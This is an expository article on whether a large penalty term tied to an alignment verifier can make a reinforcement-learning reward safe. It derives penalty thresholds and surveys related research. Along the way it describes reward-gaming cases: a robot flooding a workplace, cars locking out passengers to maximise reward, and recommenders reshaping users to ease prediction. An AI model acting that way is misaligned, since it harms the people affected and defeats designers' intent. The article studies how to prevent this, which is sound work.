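# Can a penalty term make a reward function enforce alignment with a verifier?

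## What the penalty construction says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Designers rarely manage to write down everything that matters, so a strong search can find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Researchers call this the alignment problem. One simple repair is to keep the reward as it is and subtract a large penalty whenever the outcome is unacceptable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) wrote this repair as one line of algebra in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* and called it trivial. In the next sentence they added that the real difficulty is writing the test for "unacceptable" as a computer program.

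### Policies, trajectories and rewards

At each step i the world is in some state s_i. The agent (the program that acts) usually can't see the whole state, so it receives an observation o_i, such as a camera image. It then takes an action a_i. A trajectory is one complete run, (s_1, a_1), …, (s_T, a_T). A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions from observations. The rule may be random, so π(a|o) is the probability of action a after observation o. This definition also covers policies with memory, because the current observation can include past ones.

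The task reward R assigns a number to a whole trajectory. If someone asks for coffee at time i and gets it at time j, the reward can be i − j, which falls by one point for each unit of waiting.

Since the world and the policy may both be random, a policy determines a probability distribution over trajectories, P_π, rather than a single trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product with three factors per step: the chance of the state given everything so far, the chance of the observation given the state, and the chance of the action given the observation. The expected reward E_π[R] is the average of R over this distribution, and training looks for a policy that maximizes it. The learner sets only the third factor, but its actions affect later states. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner raises its reward by changing the distribution of what happens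 in the world.

The usual toy example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom goes on pouring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, has used the scene in several talks. In MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), the broom becomes a robot that earns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water earns no extra reward, but the robot maximises its expected reward, which rises with the probability that the cauldron is full. According to a later talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a robot already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full will still use any spare resources to raise that probability, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

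Suppose a careful policy fills the cauldron, stops, and leaves it full with probability 0.999. A second policy keeps pouring until the workplace is under water, and leaves the cauldron full with probability 0.9999 (an assumed figure). Each policy's expected reward equals its probability of leaving the cauldron full. The robot floods the workplace for a gain of 0.0009 because R does not penalize flooding.

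### Verifier, δ-aligned distribution, aligned objective

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give three definitions before their remark. The first is of the alignment verifier R_a, which takes the sequence of states in a trajectory and returns 1 if the sequence accords with human interests and 0 if it does not. R_a does not take the actions as input, but this loses no generality, because a state can include a record of what the agent just did. For the cauldron, let R_a return 0 if the workplace floods and 1 otherwise.

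A distribution over state sequences is δ-aligned under the second definition if P[R_a = 1] ≥ 1 − δ. The violation probability q is the chance that a policy produces a trajectory to which the verifier gives 0, so the condition is q ≤ δ. In the example, the careful policy has q = 0 and the pouring policy has q = 1.

The third definition concerns reward functions. A policy is an ε-maximiser of a reward function R if its expected reward is within ε of the best achievable. R is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every ε-maximiser is δ-aligned, so a single exception disqualifies it. With ε = 0.001, both cauldron policies are ε-maximisers. The careful one is acceptable, but the pouring one disqualifies R for every δ below 1. A larger ε makes the definition harder to satisfy, because more policies have to be δ-aligned.

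The authors think that people usually use "the alignment problem" to mean the case ε = δ = 0, in which no optimum of the reward may lead to catastrophe. MIRI notes that the robot can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable. If so, no policy is optimal, and a reward that plainly encourages flooding passes the test because there is no optimum to check. Any ε above zero avoids this problem.

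### Remark 1

The construction replaces the task reward R by the penalised reward

R + c(R_a − 1),

where the penalty weight c is, in the authors' words, "a very large scalar". When the verifier returns 1 the bracket is zero and the trajectory keeps its reward. When the verifier returns 0 the bracket is −1 and the trajectory loses c. With c = 100, the cauldron robot faces these scores:

| Trajectory | R | R_a | Penalised reward |
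|---|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full, floor dry | 1 | 1 | 1 + 100 × 0 = 1 |
| Cauldron full, workplace flooded | 1 | 0 | 1 + 100 × (−1) = −99 |
| Cauldron empty, floor dry | 0 | 1 | 0 + 100 × 0 = 0 |

An empty cauldron in a dry room now scores higher than a full one in a flooded room, which matches how most people would rank them. The −1 in the bracket is just for convenience, because R + cR_a differs from this version by the constant c and so would rank all policies in the same order.

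For a whole policy, the average of R_a − 1 is −q, so the expected penalised reward is E_π[R] − cq. The careful policy stays at 0.999 and the pouring policy drops from 0.9999 to −99.0001. If these were the only two policies, c = 0.01 would be enough to reverse their order, so c does not always need to be "very large".

The remark makes two claims. The first, a mathematical one, is that a big enough penalty aligns almost any reward function with an exact verifier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not prove this or list the exceptions that "almost" allows for. The second is that people often have only an intuitive notion of R_a, which is hard to express efficiently as a computer function. This is an observation about what people are able to write down, so its support has to come from examples rather than a theorem.

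In one of the paper's examples, a company deploys self-driving cars and keeps training them with a reward that adds up three sensible terms, which lower the reward for accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerky movement. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, the doors lock, and the cars leave to cruise the highway at exactly the legal speed, where no passenger can disturb them. There are no accidents, the ride is smooth, and the reward is close to its maximum. Anyone watching would reject this trajectory at once, but none of the designers had thought to write a rule against it.

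The cauldron example has the same problem on a smaller scale. MIRI lists some of what Mickey's reward leaves out: −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". A verifier that checks only for water on the floor still returns 1 if the robot knocks somebody down on the way to the tap. In that case c is multiplied by zero, so its value makes no difference.

A natural response is to look for one general quantity that covers the whole list. MIRI tries this by subtracting a measure of the robot's "impact" on the world from the cauldron reward. This has the same form as the penalised reward, except that the impact measure is graded and R_a is yes or no. The first candidate counts how many variables in the robot's world model an action disturbs. It works until the model includes Newtonian gravity, because every movement then disturbs practically everything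 and all actions receive the same penalty. The second candidate measures how far the world ends up from where it would have been had the robot done nothing. Under this measure, a robot that cures a patient's cancer gets a smaller penalty if the patient dies anyway, because the death statistics don't change. The subtraction works as designed in both attempts, but neither quantity measures impact correctly.

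### Why the authors set it aside

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the construction but do not develop it. They object to the third definition, which they consider too broad to be about AI. In their example, self-driving cars work as intended, but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows. A verifier that judges whole histories of the world returns 0 for the unrest, so the cars' reward function counts as misaligned. By that standard, the combustion engine is also misaligned because it contributes to climate change, and so is cattle farming because it emits methane. They conclude that a theory that condemns every technology is of no use.

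They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is strategic when the learner changes the distribution of events in the world during optimisation to earn reward. It is agnostic when the learner only fits the world as it is and harm comes later, through what they call a butterfly effect. Their example of agnostic misalignment is Netflix, whose recommendation system learned viewers' tastes from data. Binge viewing emerged only after the launch. In *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, a set of slides on the same work, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua call the strategic problem unique to AI and say that only an end to progress would avoid the agnostic one.

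The authors formalize the split with a buffered environment, which is in effect a simulator. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in the simulator and the policy it produces is δ-aligned there. Harm that appears only in the real world no longer counts against the learner. The new definition still contains a verifier, so the second claim of Remark 1 now applies within the simulator, where the authors assume that a human observer can serve as R_a.

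The paper's main theorem is that "learning from data" is non-strategic. Learning from data covers supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning, in which a program fits a fixed collection of examples. In the proof, each state is an example (x, y), drawn at random, and the learner's prediction is its action. Predictions don't affect which examples arrive, and the verifier is defined on states alone, without actions. Its verdicts are therefore the same whatever the learner does, and if the original data were acceptable, they remain so.

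The whole proof depends on the examples arriving independently of the predictions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study what happens when the examples depend on the predictions. They do not discuss the strategic/agnostic distinction, but their paper is probably the closest thing in print to a reply. They start with a recommender whose designers score it on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

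In the simplest experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best predictions are 0 and 0 if the learner doesn't try to influence the numbers. However, predicting above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. This strategy makes predictions less accurate now and more accurate later. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the learner to reduce its current error, did not lead learners to use it. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often used the strategy, although the loss function had not changed.

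They saw a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender trained by supervised learning. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and made its users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation is crude, and they built the possibility of drift into it by hand, so it can't be used to estimate what real recommenders do. But it shows that changing the training procedure can turn a learner that ignores its influence on people into one that exploits it.

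This bears on the Netflix example. A service that keeps retraining on the clicks of viewers it has already influenced does not meet the theorem's premise, even if every component of it is supervised learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could classify such retraining as learning from experience in the real world, which they call categorically unsafe, and they explicitly warn against releasing a product and then letting it learn from its users. The theorem would still hold under that classification, but the safe category would include only systems whose outputs never feed back into their data. That would exclude many products that their makers would describe as "learning from data".

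The algebra of Remark 1 holds or fails regardless of which harms one blames on AI. The remark describes c only as "very large", but the size required must depend on R, ε, δ and which policies are available. The third definition covers only policies within ε of the maximum. Training may produce a policy outside that range, and a heavy penalty may itself change which policy training reaches. A programmer, a human judge or another trained model also has to supply R_a, and any of them can be wrong about a trajectory.

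## How large the penalty must be when the verifier is exact

If the verifier is right about every trajectory, simple algebra gives a large enough penalty weight. The weight depends on the range of the task reward, how far the policy may fall below the best score (ε), how much risk people accept (δ), and how safe the safest available policy is.

### A sufficient weight

Suppose the reward R always lies in a range of width B. For the cauldron robot, which earns 0 or 1, B = 1. Let q* be the lowest violation probability that any available policy achieves, and let π* be a policy that achieves it. A policy π with violation probability q has expected penalised reward E_π[R] − cq.

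Now let π be any ε-maximiser of the penalised reward. It can't score more than ε below π*:

E_π[R] − cq ≥ E_π*[R] − cq* − ε.

Collecting the penalties on one side gives

c(q − q*) ≤ E_π[R] − E_π*[R] + ε.

The two expected rewards differ by at most B, so the right side is at most B + ε. Dividing by c gives

q ≤ q* + (B + ε)/c.

Every ε-maximiser is therefore δ-aligned if

c ≥ (B + ε)/(δ − q*), provided that δ is greater than q*.

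With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives these weights:

| Lowest achievable violation probability q* | Sufficient c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 |
| 0.0005 | 2,020 |
| 0.0009 | 10,100 |
| above 0.001 | none |

The weight c grows without limit as q* approaches δ. Multiplying R and ε by ten also multiplies c by ten, so "very large" means large compared with B/δ.

No formula in these four quantities could give a smaller penalty and still work for every problem. Suppose a car can stay parked, which earns 0 at no risk, or drive, which earns 1 with a violation probability of 0.0011. That is slightly too risky for δ = 0.001. Driving scores 1 − 0.0011c, and with ε = 0.01 it remains an ε-maximiser as long as it scores no more than 0.01 below staying parked, which holds until c passes about 918. If the risk were just above 0.001, driving would remain an ε-maximiser until c was almost 1,010.

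Many problems need a much smaller penalty weight. The derivation uses B only to limit how much more task reward π can earn than π*. The careful cauldron policy never floods the room and fills the cauldron with probability 0.999, so no policy can earn more than 0.001 above it. Replacing B with 0.001 reduces the sufficient weight from 1,010 to 0.011/0.001 = 11. To make this replacement, a designer has to know how well the safest policy does the task. The general formula requires only the range of R and either q* or an upper bound on it.

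### What "almost every" leaves out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that their result holds for "almost every" reward function. The exceptions are problems without a finite B or without a δ above q*, both of which the derivation requires.

Suppose the reward is unbounded. The robot earns one point per litre poured, the tap never runs dry, and the room floods after 100 litres. An acceptable policy earns at most 100 points, while a policy that pours n litres, with n above 100, earns n − c, where c is the penalty. If c is 1,000,000, pouring 2,000,000 litres earns 1,000,000 points. Increasing c only increases how much the robot must pour before flooding the room earns more than 100 points.

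This penalised reward has no upper limit, so it has no ε-maximisers and formally counts as aligned for every ε. However, a search that keeps raising the score will end in a flood. Capping the reward makes B finite again, but if the cap is a billion litres, c must be about a billion.

Optimisation theorists face a related difficulty when the set of options is unbounded. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) cites only six earlier works on penalties for such sets and derives new conditions under which a finite penalty weight is enough.

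A bounded reward doesn't help if no acceptable policy is available. When q* is above δ, every policy, including every ε-maximiser, exceeds the accepted risk whatever the value of c. In the extreme case, where every policy is certain to violate, each loses exactly c, so the penalty doesn't change their ranking and the agent pursues R as if there were no verifier.

One can sometimes check before training whether the limit is achievable. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason under a worst-case limit on a cost, proposes taking correct answers from a model trained by imitation, measuring the worst cost reached in each, and setting the limit at a high quantile of those costs. Most of the sampled answers then meet the limit, which is good evidence that it is achievable in text generation, where the model picks every word and could produce an acceptable answer again.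 The evidence is weaker for a robot, because one acceptable run in a random world may have been luck.

Making c infinite doesn't solve the problem either. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a control-theory paper, describes the usual practice of assigning an infinite penalty to leaving the permitted set of states and actions. Values are then finite only in states from which some policy is certain to stay inside that set. From any other state, every policy has a value of minus infinity, so the values can't rank a safer policy above a less safe one. A finite penalty still can: with c = 1,000, a policy that violates 1% of the time loses 10 points, while one that violates 99% of the time loses 990.

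There may also be no acceptable policy because the agent acts on its observations, while the verifier checks the full state. Suppose water is already running and a robot must turn one of two valves. One stops the flow and the other floods the room, but the robot can't tell which is which. If each is equally likely to be the right one, every policy has q = 0.5, including choosing at random. Labels that the robot could see would lower q* to 0, which no penalty can do. If the robot may also leave both valves alone and doing so is harmless, a large c makes it do that, so its limited observations reduce task reward instead of safety.

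### Demanding no violations at all

The formula gives no valid c for δ = 0, because the denominator is then zero or negative. A different derivation wouldn't help, because no finite c rules out all violations when ε is above zero, agents can act at random, and some policy violates.

To see this, suppose that before each run an agent chooses some violating policy with probability p, and otherwise follows a policy with the highest penalised reward. The violating policy scores at most B + c less, so the mixture loses at most p(B + c). If p = ε/(B + c), the mixture is still an ε-maximiser. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and c = 1,000,000, p is about one in a hundred million. Because p is above zero, the mixture isn't 0-aligned. A larger c makes p smaller but never zero.

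The argument works only for ε > 0. For exact optima (ε = 0), a stronger result holds, at least in a finite problem, meaning one with finitely many states, observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an agent that remembers what it has observed. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies. Among those with a violation probability above q*, let g be the smallest excess. If c > B/g, the penalty for each of these policies exceeds the penalty for π* by more than B, and no gain in task reward can make up for that. Every optimal deterministic policy therefore has q = q*.

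This conclusion also holds for random policies. In such a problem, following a random policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, so its score is the average of the scores of the policies it might choose. It can be exactly optimal only if all of those policies are optimal, so it also has q = q*. If q* = 0, exactly optimal policies never commit violations, and the remark holds with a finite c.

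More generally, *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (Dolgopolik, 2020) shows that a finite weight is enough if every option that violates the constraint does so by at least some fixed amount and the penalised objective is bounded at some weight. Its threshold also has a range of objective values in the numerator and the smallest possible violation in the denominator.

The threshold is finite but can still be very large. Suppose a plan raises the task reward from 0 to 1 and leads to a violation only if 20 fair coins all land heads. The probability of a violation is 1/1,048,576, so c must exceed 1,048,576 before the agent gives up the plan, and each additional coin doubles this threshold.

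With a continuous range of options, there may be no threshold. Suppose the cauldron robot chooses a pouring speed x between 0 and 1, and the probability of a flood is x. Its expected task reward is √x, because pouring faster saves time but with diminishing benefit. The penalised reward √x − cx is highest at x = 1/(4c²), so with c = 100 the best policy floods the room with probability 0.000025. Increasing c can bring this probability below any δ above zero, but the optimal policy still has some risk of flooding for every finite c.

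### The penalty as a price

Optimisation theorists have studied such penalties for decades, usually as a way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Dolgopolik calls a penalty exact if the penalised and constrained problems have the same globally optimal solutions at every weight above some finite threshold.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof for the convex case. Applied to violation probabilities, the constrained problem is to maximise E_π[R] subject to q ≤ δ. The penalised problem is to maximise

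E_π[R] − c · max{0, q − δ}.

This version penalises only the risk above δ, whereas the reward R + c(R_a − 1) penalises all of it. The two are the same when δ = 0.

The theorem requires a concave objective and a convex constraint function. This means that a mixture of two options must do at least as well as the average of their rewards and violate the constraint by no more than the average of their violations. Lotteries over policies meet this requirement because both quantities are exactly averages when an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies. The theorem also requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly (q < δ). The penalised problem then has the same solutions as the constrained one whenever c exceeds λ*, the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

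The multiplier λ* is the amount by which the best permitted reward rises per unit of added risk when the limit δ is relaxed slightly. The car in the earlier example earns 1 by driving, at a risk of 0.0011, and 0 by staying parked. With δ = 0.001, its best permitted policy is to drive on about 91% of occasions, for an expected reward of about 0.91. An extra 0.0001 of permitted risk lets it drive more often and adds about 0.091 to that reward, so λ* is 1/0.0011, or about 909. At c = 900, the penalty for added risk is smaller than the reward gained, so the car always drives. At c = 920, the penalty is larger, so the car no longer gains by exceeding the limit.

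The proof formalises this comparison. The Lagrangian, E_π[R] − λ*(q − δ), is the expected reward minus λ* times the difference between the risk q and its limit δ. The best permitted policy maximises the Lagrangian, and its Lagrangian equals its expected reward because either q = δ or λ* = 0. When c is above λ*, any policy that breaks the limit has a penalised reward lower than its Lagrangian, which is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. Its penalised reward is therefore lower than the best permitted reward.

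Slater's condition fails when δ = 0, because no policy has a violation probability below zero. Jastrzębski and Pytlak (2026) warn in *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* that without such a regularity condition, the required weight may diverge to infinity. For example, if people permit the pouring robot a flood risk of δ, its best reward is √δ, and the marginal reward from permitting more risk is 1/(2√δ). This marginal reward is 5 at δ = 0.01 and 50 at δ = 0.0001, and grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

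This difficulty doesn't arise in finite problems because they are linear. Milosevic and colleagues recall that a finite constrained problem can be rewritten as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The graph of the best reward against permitted risk then consists of straight segments. The first segment has a finite slope, and any c above that slope is enough for exact optima.

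A designer rarely knows λ*, but a safe policy gives an upper bound on it. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, prove a bound that amounts here to λ* ≤ B/(δ − q*). This is the earlier sufficient weight with ε = 0, reached by another route. They also show that no policy beats the best permitted one by more than λ* times its excess risk. For an ε-maximiser of the penalty that charges only above δ, it follows that

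excess risk ≤ ε/(c − λ*).

If q* = 0 and the price of risk at zero is finite, the original penalty satisfies the same inequality, with q as the excess risk. For the car, the price at zero is also 909, so c = 920 is enough to keep every ε-maximiser's risk below 0.001, compared with the c = 1,010 given by the general formula.

Pandit and colleagues also measured multipliers in two simulated control tasks. Before each episode, a program observes the conditions and picks one of several ready-made controllers. The goal is to perform well while keeping the average of some unwanted quantity within a limit. The theory uses only averages, so it still applies when this quantity is a graded amount instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In the first task, a small drone flies to a set height, and the quantity is how far it rises above that height. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the multiplier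 from 0.11 to 6.04. In the second task, the program controls a building's heating and cooling, and the quantity is thermal discomfort. Tightening the limit from 30 degree-hours a day to 2 raised the multiplier from 0.10 to 0.34.

They then varied the maximum weight that their algorithm could place on the cost. The building had a multiplier of 0.31 at its main budget of 10 degree-hours. With a cap of 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 degree-hours for the whole run, while caps of 5 and 10 both brought it close to the budget. A cap of 0.1 likewise left the drone, whose multiplier was 1.16, over budget, while caps of 5, 10 and 100 gave matching results. These results support the condition that the available weight must exceed the multiplier, but they don't test a fixed penalty, because the algorithm adjusts its weight below the cap. The theoretical upper bounds on the multipliers were 9 for the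 building and 15 for the drone, roughly 29 and 13 times the true values, so a worst-case formula can greatly overstate the weight needed.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and lotteries over policies make the problem convex. The problem is not convex in a neural network's parameters. Milosevic and colleagues trained networks on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using a penalty based on their theorem with a weight of 30. The final average cost was below the limit on six tasks, but it was 53.4 on one of the other two. The results don't show whether the weight was too small for that task or training failed to find the optimum.

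The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. A common alternative in optimisation is to square the violation, which makes the penalty smooth and easier for standard methods to handle. Squaring the bracket R_a − 1 would change only its sign, since it is always 0 or −1, but squaring the violation probability q changes the incentive because q² is far smaller than q near zero. A small risk of violation then adds almost no penalty while still earning reward at the full rate.

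For the car, the gain from a risk q is about 909q and the squared penalty is cq². The gain minus the penalty is highest at q = 909/(2c), so no finite weight c brings the risk to zero, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a weight of about 455,000. The linear penalty cq brings the risk to zero at any weight above 909. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight for exact equivalence, and only certain penalties with a kink can be exact at a finite one. The expected penalty in Remark 1 is cq, which has its kink at q = 0, where its slope is already c and q can go no lower.

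### What too much weight costs

Choosing c far above any threshold can make the agent give up the entire task for a tiny reduction in the probability of a violation. If the safest policy also does the task well, a large c does not reduce task reward at the optimum. Otherwise, the agent prefers a policy with a lower violation probability whenever c times the reduction exceeds the task reward it loses. Since the task is worth at most B, the agent will give up all of it for any reduction greater than B/c. With B = 1 and c = 1,000,000, a reduction of more than one in a million is enough.

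Suppose the cauldron stands in a building with old pipes, so that the room may flood whatever the robot does. The figures below are invented:

| Policy | E[R] | q | Score at c = 1,100 | Score at c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron carefully | 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.779 | −199.001 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.11 | −100 |
| Shut off the water and watch the pipes all day | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.055 | −50 |

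All three policies are well within δ = 0.001. If these are the only policies and ε = 0.01, the general formula gives a minimum c of about 1,064. At c = 1,100 the robot fills the cauldron. Above 6,660 it prefers to watch the pipes, even though people had already accepted the risk of filling the cauldron. The useful range for c is therefore about 1,064 to 6,660. Its upper end depends on small differences between violation probabilities, which a designer is unlikely to know in advance.

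At c = 1,000,000, the robot will do more than watch the pipes if it can, because lowering q from 0.00005 to 0.00004 is worth 10 points, ten times the value of a full cauldron. Just as MIRI's robot used its spare resources to make a full cauldron slightly more certain, the penalised robot can use its own to make an objection slightly less likely, and it never finishes if q can always fall further. An exact verifier limits the damage, because the robot can't lower its risk by doing something people would find unacceptable, such as locking everyone out of a building they need. The robot can still waste effort and leave its work undone. If the verifier makes mistakes, the robot works just as hard to avoid unjustified objections as justified ones.

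In Pandit and colleagues' building task, over-weighting the penalty made performance slightly worse. Raising the cap on the penalty weight from 10 to 100 kept discomfort near the budget but increased the energy loss from 0.101 to 0.104, against 0.099 for the best permitted policy. They attribute the increase to the extra exploration that a higher cap causes in their algorithm, so it isn't the trade described above. Nothing in their algorithm pushes discomfort far below the budget either, because the weight falls to zero once estimated discomfort is within the budget.

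Penalizing only the risk above δ would give the cauldron robot the same stopping point. None of the three policies in the table would then be penalized, and the robot would fill the cauldron however large c was. But q is a property of a whole policy, so a reward function that scores one trajectory at a time cannot compute it. A bounded-risk constraint therefore needs a method that estimates q across many runs and adjusts the penalty to match.

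## Penalties in tasks that unfold over time

So far the penalty has come off the total score of a finished trajectory. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead receive a reward at every step. If r_t is the reward at step t, the total that they maximise is usually

R = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end. Rewards of at most 1 can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

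The discount also shrinks penalties. A flood at step t lowers the return by cγ^t, so with c = 1,000, a flood 100 steps ahead lowers it by 366 points at γ = 0.99 but only about 0.027 points at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the robot gains by causing the flood if that earns it a single point now. A designer could cancel the discount by setting the penalty to c/γ^t instead of c, but at γ = 0.9 the penalty after 100 steps would be about 38,000 times c and would keep growing.

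### States from which failure is still avoidable

Late penalties matter because a failure often becomes unavoidable long before it happens. A robot that has just rolled off a shelf is still undamaged, but nothing it does in the air will prevent the crash. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. Failure is unavoidable from any state outside the kernel, even if a verifier that looked only at that state would find nothing wrong.

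*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when a penalty keeps an agent inside the kernel. The environment is deterministic, so the state and action determine the next state, and rewards are bounded. The verifier is a set of failure states, and a run that enters one counts as a violation and ends there. Every run starts inside the kernel. The paper also assumes that there is some number T such that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps, whatever the agent does.

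Under these assumptions, they prove that a finite threshold c* exists. For every c above c*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can.

The proof compares leaving the kernel with staying in it. An agent that leaves earns at most r_out for that step. After that it earns at most r_doom per step until it fails, and the failure costs at least cγ^T, counted from the moment it enters the doomed states. An agent that stays earns at least r_stay for the step. From then on it can earn at least V_min, the lowest discounted total that the best safe policy achieves from any state in the kernel. Staying is better if

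r_stay + γV_min > r_out + γ[r_doom(1 + γ + … + γ^T) − cγ^T].

Solving for c gives the threshold:

c* = [r_doom(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_stay)/γ − V_min]/γ^T.

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is 0, and failure can take up to 100 steps. Then r_doom and r_out are 1, while r_stay and V_min are 0. At γ = 0.99 the bracket is 63.76 + 1.01 = 64.77. Dividing by 0.99^100, which is 0.366, gives a threshold of about 177. At γ = 0.9 the bracket is only 11.11, but 0.9^100 is 0.0000266, so the threshold is about 418,000. The same formula gives the other entries here:

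| Discount factor γ | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 12.1 | 107 |
| 0.99 | 12.7 | 177 |
| 0.9 | 22.9 | 418,000 |

As γ approaches 1, the 100-step threshold falls to 102, the most an agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. This matches the threshold B/g for finite problems without discounting. Here B is 102, and the smallest excess violation probability g is 1, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic world either always fails or never fails. Discounting therefore accounts for nearly all of the 418,000.

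As an agent becomes more patient, the penalty it needs can fall and then rise again. In an example that Massiani and colleagues solve exactly, a robot loses one point per second on a shelf until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains one point per second while it falls. The example uses continuous time and weights a reward t seconds ahead by e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a more patient robot. Suppose that crossing the shelf takes five seconds and the fall takes one. At τ = 0.2, the penalty for crashing must exceed about 59 to make the robot cross, because the robot gives so little weight to a crash one second away. The threshold drops to about 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises towards 6 for a very patient robot, which counts nearly all of the five points it would lose by crossing and the one point it would gain by falling.

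Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalise the earlier of two doomed states when one leads to the other. In the 100-step example with γ = 0.9, applying the penalty on entry to the doomed states would reduce the threshold from about 418,000 to about 11, even if the agent kept collecting a point per step until it failed. However, the designer would need to know where the kernel ends, which people rarely know. If the verifier checks only the complete trajectory, the penalty comes as late as possible, when discounting weakens it most.

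*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, by Thomas, Luo and Ma, studies a more favourable case, in which an agent can avoid unsafe states by planning a short time ahead. Their algorithm learns a model of the world and heavily penalises unsafe trajectories. The guarantees depend on that short look-ahead and a sufficiently accurate model, so they do not cover slow failures that nobody can foresee.

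### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

Too large a penalty made the robot in the previous section's leaking-pipes example give up its task, but in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, no penalty is too large. The results differ because the pipes could burst whatever the robot did, so every policy incurred some penalty and c affected the ranking of all of them. Inside the viability kernel of a deterministic world, some policies never fail and so never incur a penalty. Once c exceeds c*, the optimal policies are among these, and raising c further lowers only the scores of policies that were already worse.

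The theorem therefore doesn't cover most real machines, which face noise. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances if the agent can still avoid failure from some states whatever the disturbances are, but they don't prove this. If there are no such states, they expect, again without proof, that penalties will harm optimality, and they recommend a bounded-risk constraint.

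The size of the threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet, and that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed its best policies on a grid of heights and speeds, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite was rewarded only for resting at its proper height, any penalty above zero was enough, because earning that reward already requires it to avoid failing.

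They then tried two rewards of the kind engineers write to help a learner. One gave a point whenever the satellite was near the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite could collect that point while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the threshold rose to 111. The other subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster. This made the reward in some safe states so low that failing became the better option, and the threshold rose to 136. Neither reward directly rewards failure, and a designer could easily have assumed that a penalty of 10 was large enough for rewards of about one point.

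With no task reward, any positive penalty c works, and the optimal scores show which states are in the kernel. A state scores zero if some policy avoids failure from it, and below zero if none does. The difference can be hard to detect when failure is many steps away. At γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps from unavoidable failure scores only −0.0000266c, so estimation errors much smaller than c could hide the difference.

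### A formula for random worlds

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks with random transitions and no discounting. Every task ends in either a safe goal state or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, so a safe policy may still fail sometimes. They look for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe for any task reward, and call it the Minmax penalty.

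Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. The controllability, K here, comes from comparing pairs of different policies. For each pair, one finds the state from which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and records that difference. K is the smallest difference over all pairs. If per-step rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the penalty is

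c = (r_max − r_min) · D/K,

or −r_min if that is larger. This amount replaces the reward for the step into the unsafe state. According to their theorem, every larger amount makes the optimal policies safe and every smaller amount makes them unsafe.

The paper illustrates the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s_0, the goal is s_3, and s_1 is unsafe. In s_0, action a_1 leads to s_2 with probability 1 − z and to s_1 with probability z. Action a_2 reverses these probabilities. In s_2, both actions reach the goal with probability 1 − z and leave the agent in s_2 with probability z. The agent loses one point at every step until the task ends.

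With z = 0, action a_1 reaches the goal in two steps and scores −2. Action a_2 ends in the unsafe state after one step and scores −1, so the agent prefers it. The agent switches to a_1 when the reward for entering s_1 is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, a penalty of 2, because D = 2, K = 1 and the reward range is 1 (from −1 for an ordinary step to 0 after the end).

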